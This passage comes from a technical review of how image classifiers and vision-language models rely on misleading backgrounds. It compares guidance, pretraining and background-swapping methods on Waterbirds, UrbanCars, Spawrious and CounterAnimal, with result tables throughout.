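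The paper describes the result as robustness without examples from the minority groups. As with the pairs, this is true of the Waterbirds-100 pictures used in the third stage but not of training as a whole. The pretraining places about 5,000 birds on scenes from 50 categories, including ocean and rainforest, so it includes many landbirds over water and waterbirds among trees. The method also requires outlines of the birds, though they needn't be perfect, and rectangular boxes still gave 82.5% with CLIP. With enough different scenes per bird, 50 birds were nearly as good as the full set.

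The cost shows up when the encoder has to recognise scenery. The researchers asked CLIP to name scenes zero-shot, before and after the pretraining:

| Share of pictures named correctly | Original CLIP | After pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 76% | 94% |
| Waterbird | 68% | 75% |
| Ocean | 81% | 1% |
| Rainforest | 79% | 5% |
| Pond | 90% | 41% |
| Classroom | 93% | 0% |

This differs somewhat from the background task because the scene pictures have no birds and zero-shot naming depends on the match between image and text. The pretraining may have disrupted that match without erasing information about the scenery. A linear layer trained on land and water labels might still distinguish the two, just as retraining the last layer recovered information about the bird in earlier experiments.

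Another measurement suggests that there would be less background information to recover. The researchers compared the encoder's outputs for the same class of bird on land and on water, dividing the distance between the two averages by the spread within them. For CLIP, this ratio fell from 30.4 to 2.2. Swapping forest for water behind a bird now changes the output far less, so a background classifier built on this encoder would probably do badly. The researchers present this as a deliberate trade-off, which is reasonable if the user only wants to identify birds. To classify backgrounds, someone would have to repeat the pretraining with the scene fixed and the birds varying.

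Training the encoder further can also weaken the invariance. When the researchers unfroze the encoder and trained all of it on the Waterbirds training pictures, worst-group accuracy dropped sharply, so they advise keeping the encoder frozen.

### What each method receives

| Method | Information about which cue to use | Conflict images in training | Background task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GALS | A few phrases, which CLIP turns into a map for each picture | None | Improved |
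| Energy loss | Boxes around the bird in about 48 pictures | None | Improved in most networks, worse in some |
| Invariance Pair Guidance | 124 pairs that differ in the misleading cue | 124 | Improved |
| R4RR | Lists of class names and background terms, turned into maps | None | Not tested |
| Self-supervised masking | None beyond the labels | None | Not tested |
| Explanation-based distillation | A teacher network's outputs and explanations | Depends on the teacher | Not tested |
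| Anchor pretraining | Bird outlines and a large supply of scenes | Many, during pretraining | Not tested, but scene naming collapsed |

On the bird task, methods that train the network on images where the bird and background conflict score far higher than GALS and the Energy loss, which only mark where to look. A map of the puffin discourages the network from using the bamboo, but the network never has to classify a puffin in bamboo during training. Training with a pair tests this case directly and corrects the network when it gets it wrong.

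The 29.6-point lead of Invariance Pair Guidance over GALS is therefore a poor measure of which training procedure is better. Last-layer retraining is a closer comparison because it also uses a small number of conflict images. It raised a network trained without any such images to 89.9% on birds, slightly above the 86.3% that Invariance Pair Guidance reached with 124 pairs, although the training sets and settings differ. Running both methods on the same 248 pictures, once with bird labels and once with background labels, would show whether the two-step update adds anything beyond the pictures themselves.

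## How far the results carry: vision-language models and other pictures

Guidance methods are meant to give a network the information that the task is about the bird, or about the background. A vision-language model takes a written question along with the picture, so the question can supply that information. The model also needs no training on the composites, so it is never trained on their labels, which fit both cues equally well. If ambiguous labels were the only reason classifiers use the wrong cue, such a model should do about as well on conflict images as on aligned ones.

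### Asking about the bird in words

In practice, these models do worse on images where the background doesn't match the bird. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before answering. In the plain version of the prompt, they asked "Is the bird in the image a waterbird or a landbird?" and told the model to work step by step. In a second version, they told the model to reason from "the foreground bird's attributes".

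| Model | Aligned: plain question | Aligned: told to use the bird | Conflict: plain question | Conflict: told to use the bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 94.4% | 92.9% | 80.7% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 93.6% | 94.1% | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| R1-OneVision | 93.9% | 93.9% | 63.0% | 66.3% |
| Intern-S1-mini | 93.2% | 92.4% | 56.7% | 58.7% |

The instruction raised every model's accuracy on conflict images by 1.8 to 4.0 points, but gaps of 8 to 34 points between aligned and conflict images remained. GLM-4.1V's accuracy on aligned images fell by 1.5 points, as expected if the background had been helping there and now helped less.

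*Automated Background Swapping* gave Qwen3-VL-Thinking a blunter instruction: "Ignore the background for your answer." The model's worst-group accuracy was 70.6% and its average accuracy was 86.5%. The average is close to the 86% that Bae and colleagues' instructed Qwen model would have if aligned and conflict images counted equally. The worst-group accuracy is slightly below the 74.9% of a ResNet-50 given standard training with the 240 conflict images of Waterbirds-95, and far above the 33.4% of one trained without them.

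The two papers disagree about how much the instruction matters. *Automated Background Swapping* reports a significant drop without it but gives no figure, while Bae and colleagues found a small effect. Even without the instruction, their question names the bird and asks for reasoning. The question in *Automated Background Swapping* asks what the picture shows and calls for a one-word answer, so the instruction may have a larger effect there.

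Bae and colleagues print in full one failure on a conflict image, which shows a waterbird flying near yellow flowers. The model wrote that the bird might be a plover and that shorebirds are waterbirds, but then answered "landbird" because the bird was in a field and not near water. With the instruction added, the model cited the long pointed beak and narrow wings and answered "waterbird". Across the whole test, scenery made up a smaller share of the evidence each model cited when the instruction was added.

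The word "waterbird" is part of the trouble because it means a bird that lives on or near water, which makes the bird's surroundings seem relevant to the question.

The question settles what the answer should be about, but leaves open which evidence to use. Let $x_b$ be the bird's appearance and $x_s$ the scenery, and suppose the two are independent once the type of bird is known. The odds that the bird is a waterbird ($W$) rather than a landbird ($L$) are then

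$$\frac{P(W\mid x_b,x_s)}{P(L\mid x_b,x_s)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(L)}\cdot\frac{P(x_b\mid W)}{P(x_b\mid L)}\cdot\frac{P(x_s\mid W)}{P(x_s\mid L)}.$$

Suppose that 90% of ordinary waterbird photographs and 20% of landbird photographs show water, and that the two types are equally common. A land background then divides the odds that the bird is a waterbird by eight. If a puffin in a sharp picture has odds of 40 to 1 from its appearance alone, the land background lowers them to 5 to 1, and it is still classified as a waterbird. A distant gull that starts at 4 to 1 drops to 1 to 2 and is classified as a landbird.

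This reasoning is sound for ordinary photographs. On the Waterbirds test set, however, the last factor should be one, because each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water. A model trained on ordinary photographs can't account for this balance unless the prompt describes it. Even then, the model has to keep the evidence from the bird separate from the evidence from the scenery, and the table suggests that the four models do this only partly.

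### How much depends on the set-up

CLIP's scores on Waterbirds vary too much for a single figure to represent them. *Automated Background Swapping* reports a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 31.5% for a very large version, ViT-bigG-14. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports 70.1% for waterbirds on land, the lowest of the four groups, and 88.3% for waterbirds on water. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) lists 72.9% for a ResNet-50 version and 83.6% for ViT-L-14. The versions differ in architecture and training data, and the wording of the labels may differ too.

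Rubinstein and colleagues also tried removing the scenery before giving the picture to CLIP. A segmentation model split each picture into regions, and CLIP classified one region at a time on a grey background. The ViT-L-14 score rose from 83.6% to 96.0%, but only when the procedure picked the region where CLIP gave the correct label the highest probability, which requires knowing the correct label. When it chose the region by how uncertain several CLIP models were about each one, the score was 86.8%. Unless the labels were corrected, the 96.0% is also suspicious because a perfect bird classifier would score only about 93% on waterbirds on land.

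Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Feature Eraser*, object to using older tests of this kind on vision-language models, because the misleading correlation is in a small training set that these models never use, and because the test photographs or close copies of them may be in the models' training data. The second point is a real concern for Waterbirds, whose birds and scenes come from public collections. A model trained on the original photographs with their species names would probably recognize the birds more easily, and would look less dependent on the background than it is.

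The first point is weaker here, because waterbirds and water also appear together in web photographs. Ma and colleagues' method improved CLIP's accuracy on its worst Waterbirds group by more than 25%, so CLIP was evidently using a shortcut. Their replacement test uses generated pictures that reverse familiar pairings of object and background. CLIP correctly classified about 42% of spiders shown on beaches, which it tended to label "crab", and 90% when the beach was removed. This matches the pattern in the ResNet-50s that recognised birds on a grey background but not in the wrong scenery.

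Neither Bae and colleagues nor *Automated Background Swapping* asked the same models the reversed question, whether the background is land or water. This would be easy to test, since every test picture already has both labels. One network's two worst-group accuracies cannot add up to more than 100%, but that limit would not apply here, because the question is part of the input and the same model can answer each question differently. A model that used only the feature it was asked about would score close to 100% on both tasks, apart from the mislabelled birds. A model that lost 20 points on conflict images when asked about the bird, but none when asked about the background, would have a problem specific to birds, perhaps because "waterbird" already refers to a habitat.

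### UrbanCars: two misleading cues at once

Waterbirds was designed with one misleading cue, the background. If the pictures contain a third cue, a method can stop a network from using the background without making it rely on the bird. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, introduces UrbanCars to test for this. Each picture has a car in the centre, a second object to its right and a scene behind them. The task is to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows, in the same proportions. The two correlations are independent, so the background and the object both mismatch the car's type in only 0.25% of the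 training pictures.

Li and colleagues measure how far accuracy falls, from its level on pictures distributed like the training set, when one cue or both are wrong. They trained group DRO with labels for both cues and with labels for only one:

| Training | Accuracy on the usual mix | Drop: wrong background | Drop: wrong object | Drop: both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
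| Group DRO, both cues labelled | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

When only the background was labelled, the network relied much less on the background and more than twice as much on the object. Labelling only the object had the opposite effect. A high score on Waterbirds is therefore evidence that a method stopped a network from using the background, but weaker evidence that it would make a network use the intended object in pictures with more cues.

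On UrbanCars, CutMix, a standard augmentation that pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another and mixes their labels, increased the drop in accuracy for a wrong background from 15.3 to 45.0 points. Similarly, in *Automated Background Swapping*, a combination of CutMix, whole-picture blending and colour changes lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100 from 33.4% to 15.9%. Blending alone slightly reduced both drops on UrbanCars, so CutMix is the more likely cause of the fall on Waterbirds-100. This may be because a random rectangle often contains recognisable scenery but only a piece of the car or bird.

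Li and colleagues also compared one network's answers with three sets of labels, for the car, the background and the object, on validation pictures in which the cues were unrelated. After one pass through the training data, 82.6% of the answers matched the background and 60.6% matched the object. After the second, both figures were about 71%. The timing matters for methods such as JTT, which learn from an early network's mistakes. Stopping JTT's first network after one pass reduced the drop for a wrong background to 8.1 points but increased the drop for a wrong object to 13.3. Stopping it after two passes gave drops of 23.3 and 5.3 points, respectively.

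Agreement with the background fell by 11 points in a single pass here, which also makes the suggested explanation for Petryk and colleagues' mismatched baselines on Waterbirds-100 more plausible. That explanation requires a network's preference to drift by at least 13 points during training.

### Spawrious: generated dogs

Spawrious contains pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, such as desert and snow, all made by a text-to-image model. In its "one-to-one" versions, 90% of each breed's training pictures have that breed's own background, and the other 10% have a background common to all four breeds. In the "many-to-many" versions, two breeds appear only with one pair of backgrounds, and the other two only with another pair. Both kinds change the pairings of breed and background at test time.

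*Automated Background Swapping* ran its own method on Spawrious as well as on Waterbirds. The method makes the missing conflict images out of the training pictures:

1. Train a small network to separate bird from background on a 16-by-16 grid, using the 287 hand-marked pictures.
2. Use it to cut the bird out of every training picture, and fill the hole in the scenery with a network trained for that purpose.
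3. Paste each bird, after random turning, shifting and resizing, onto scenery taken from either class, and train on the result with the bird's label.

On Waterbirds-100, this raised worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 92.2%. The method of Chang and colleagues, which had exact outlines for every bird, reached 79.1% in the same comparison. The realism of the filled-in scenery hardly matters, since filling the hole with the picture's average colour lowered accuracy by only about two points. Marking too little of the bird lowers it much more. The paper covers only the bird task, but the reversed version would need little more than new labels, because the source of each piece of scenery shows whether it is land or water.

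| Spawrious, worst group | Plain training | Group DRO | Background swapping | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 79.6% |
| One-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 54.9% | 72.5% | 90.3% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.7% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 81.1% | 77.6% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 50.7% | 47.3% | 78.0% | 87.2% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 79.9% |

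Group DRO beat plain training in all three one-to-one versions, where the common background partly breaks the correlation. In the many-to-many versions, it scored 3.4 to 4.2 points below plain training. The loss on the medium and hard versions could come from variation between runs, but the loss on the easy version is larger than that variation, so group DRO may have done some harm there. These results agree with those on Waterbirds, where group DRO helped only when conflict images were present.

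The CLIP model that got 31.5% of its worst group right on Waterbirds scored at least 79.6% on every version of Spawrious, and beat all the trained networks on three of them. The paper's explanation is that dogs are common in web photographs and that breeds have no strong link to particular settings. The odds calculation above predicts the same result, since a beach leaves the odds unchanged if labradors are no more typical of beaches than bulldogs are. Both datasets test a correlation that a network picks up from the training set, but Waterbirds also tests one that a model may have learned beforehand.

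Background swapping works unevenly on other datasets. It fell to 64.3% on the hardest version of Spawrious, but reached 87.2% on a set of generated vehicle pictures where plain training scored 9.5%. It may have an advantage on Waterbirds because the training pictures it produces and the test pictures are both cut-and-paste composites.

### CounterAnimal: unedited photographs

CounterAnimal contains unedited photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the website iNaturalist. They are divided into a "common" part with typical backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, and a "counter" part with less typical ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP models do clearly worse on the counter part. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the photographs, describes the drop as a sign that CLIP relies partly on the background.

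Rubinstein and colleagues tested that reading by replacing the backgrounds in both parts with grey. If the background caused the whole drop, this should have made the two parts about equally easy. For the ViT-L-14 version of CLIP, the gap shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5, or to 8.8 when the procedure chose the region without using the correct label, so more than half of it remained. The background does mislead CLIP on natural photographs, which agrees with the Waterbirds results, but animals in unusual places also seem to be harder to recognise even without the background. They might be further away or partly hidden.

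This complicates the Waterbirds-100-style test that *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* builds from CounterAnimal. The test set combines the reversed pairings with a held-out fifth of the matched ones. The paper reasonably states that a model relying on the background is bound to fail, but a model that recognises the animal could also lose points because the reversed photographs may be harder. Waterbirds avoids this problem because a researcher can paste the same puffin onto both backgrounds.

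### When the background is evidence

Birdwatchers use habitat to identify birds, so a test that treats habitat only as a distraction could favor classifiers that are worse at identifying birds. Nguyen, Chen and Nguyen (2023), in *Leveraging Habitat Information for Fine-grained Bird Identification*, measured how much habitat helps. Their classifiers had to name the exact species in CUB, the source of the bird images in Waterbirds, or one of 555 categories in a larger collection, NABirds. The researchers cut birds out of the training photographs, pasted them onto other habitats, and trained the classifiers on both the originals and the composites.

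| ResNet-50, composites added to training | CUB: ordinary photographs | CUB: background blacked out | NABirds: ordinary photographs | NABirds: background blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.81% | 76.08% | 80.23% | 65.18% |
| Habitats of the same species | 87.02% | 76.75% | 80.72% | 67.36% |
| Habitats of species that live in similar places | 87.04% | 77.80% | 81.06% | 67.14% |
| Unrelated habitats | 86.26% | 78.94% | 79.21% | 69.18% |

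Training with suitable habitats raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by 0.2 to 0.8 points, while training with unrelated ones lowered it by 0.6 to 1.0. When the background was missing, training with unrelated habitats gave the best results, 3 to 4 points above the original network. The CUB gains alone are weak evidence, because an accuracy of 87% on 5,794 pictures has a standard error of about 0.4 points, but the direction was the same on NABirds and with a second type of network. The ResNet-50 also identified 5.5% of the CUB species correctly from scenery with the bird removed, compared with the 0.5% expected from guessing.

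Adding unrelated habitats has roughly the same effect as swapping backgrounds, so the table gives an idea of how much accuracy on other pictures one might give up to get a good Waterbirds score. Someone identifying birds where they normally live would lose up to a point of accuracy, while someone whose pictures come from zoos or have blurred backgrounds would probably gain. Nguyen and colleagues note that a bird may nest in one habitat and feed in another, so even correct habitat information is hard to supply. Their habitats are also much finer than land and water, and they don't measure how much the land/water distinction alone would help.

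### What the pasted birds leave out, and why they are still useful

In Waterbirds, the misleading cue lies entirely outside the bird, so any method that finds the bird's outline can remove the cue. Isolating the car likewise removes both misleading cues in UrbanCars. Other shortcuts overlap with the object. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained networks associate a watermark of Chinese characters with cardboard boxes, since many training photographs of boxes carry one. Laying a transparent watermark over the centre of every test picture cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. An outline can't separate the watermark from the object beneath it, so GALS, the Energy loss and background swapping could all do well on Waterbirds and still be unable to remove this kind of shortcut.

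The editing itself can affect a model that reasons in words. When Bae and colleagues tried pasting extra objects into photographs for another test, some models wrote that "the image might be a composite or edited photo", so the researchers switched to an image generator. The Waterbirds pictures are also cut-and-paste composites, so a model's answer to a puffin in bamboo may partly be a reaction to an odd-looking picture. Comparing these pictures with aligned images partly controls for this because both have the same cut edges, but a seabird in a forest is still odder than one over a lake.

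A test can use more than two backgrounds and still be controlled. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) places each of 33 kinds of object, from African elephants to warplanes, on every one of its generated backgrounds, which include water, snow, forest, desert and indoor scenes.

Unlike CounterAnimal, Waterbirds-100 lets a researcher set the correlation between bird and background exactly and move a bird from one background to another, so a change in the classifier's answer has few possible causes. Reversing the task also takes almost no extra work, and the reversed task exposed the faulty guidance at the input layer of the ordinary ResNet-50. CounterAnimal has no equally simple reversed task, because its backgrounds vary from animal to animal and its photographs are not evenly spread over them.

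UrbanCars could have this property too. Its cars, backgrounds and objects all carry the same two labels, urban and country. If the backgrounds and the objects each matched the cars in 100% of training images instead of 95%, the training labels would be identical for three different tasks. A method with guidance would then have to classify by each cue in turn, on test images where the other two cues indicated the wrong label.
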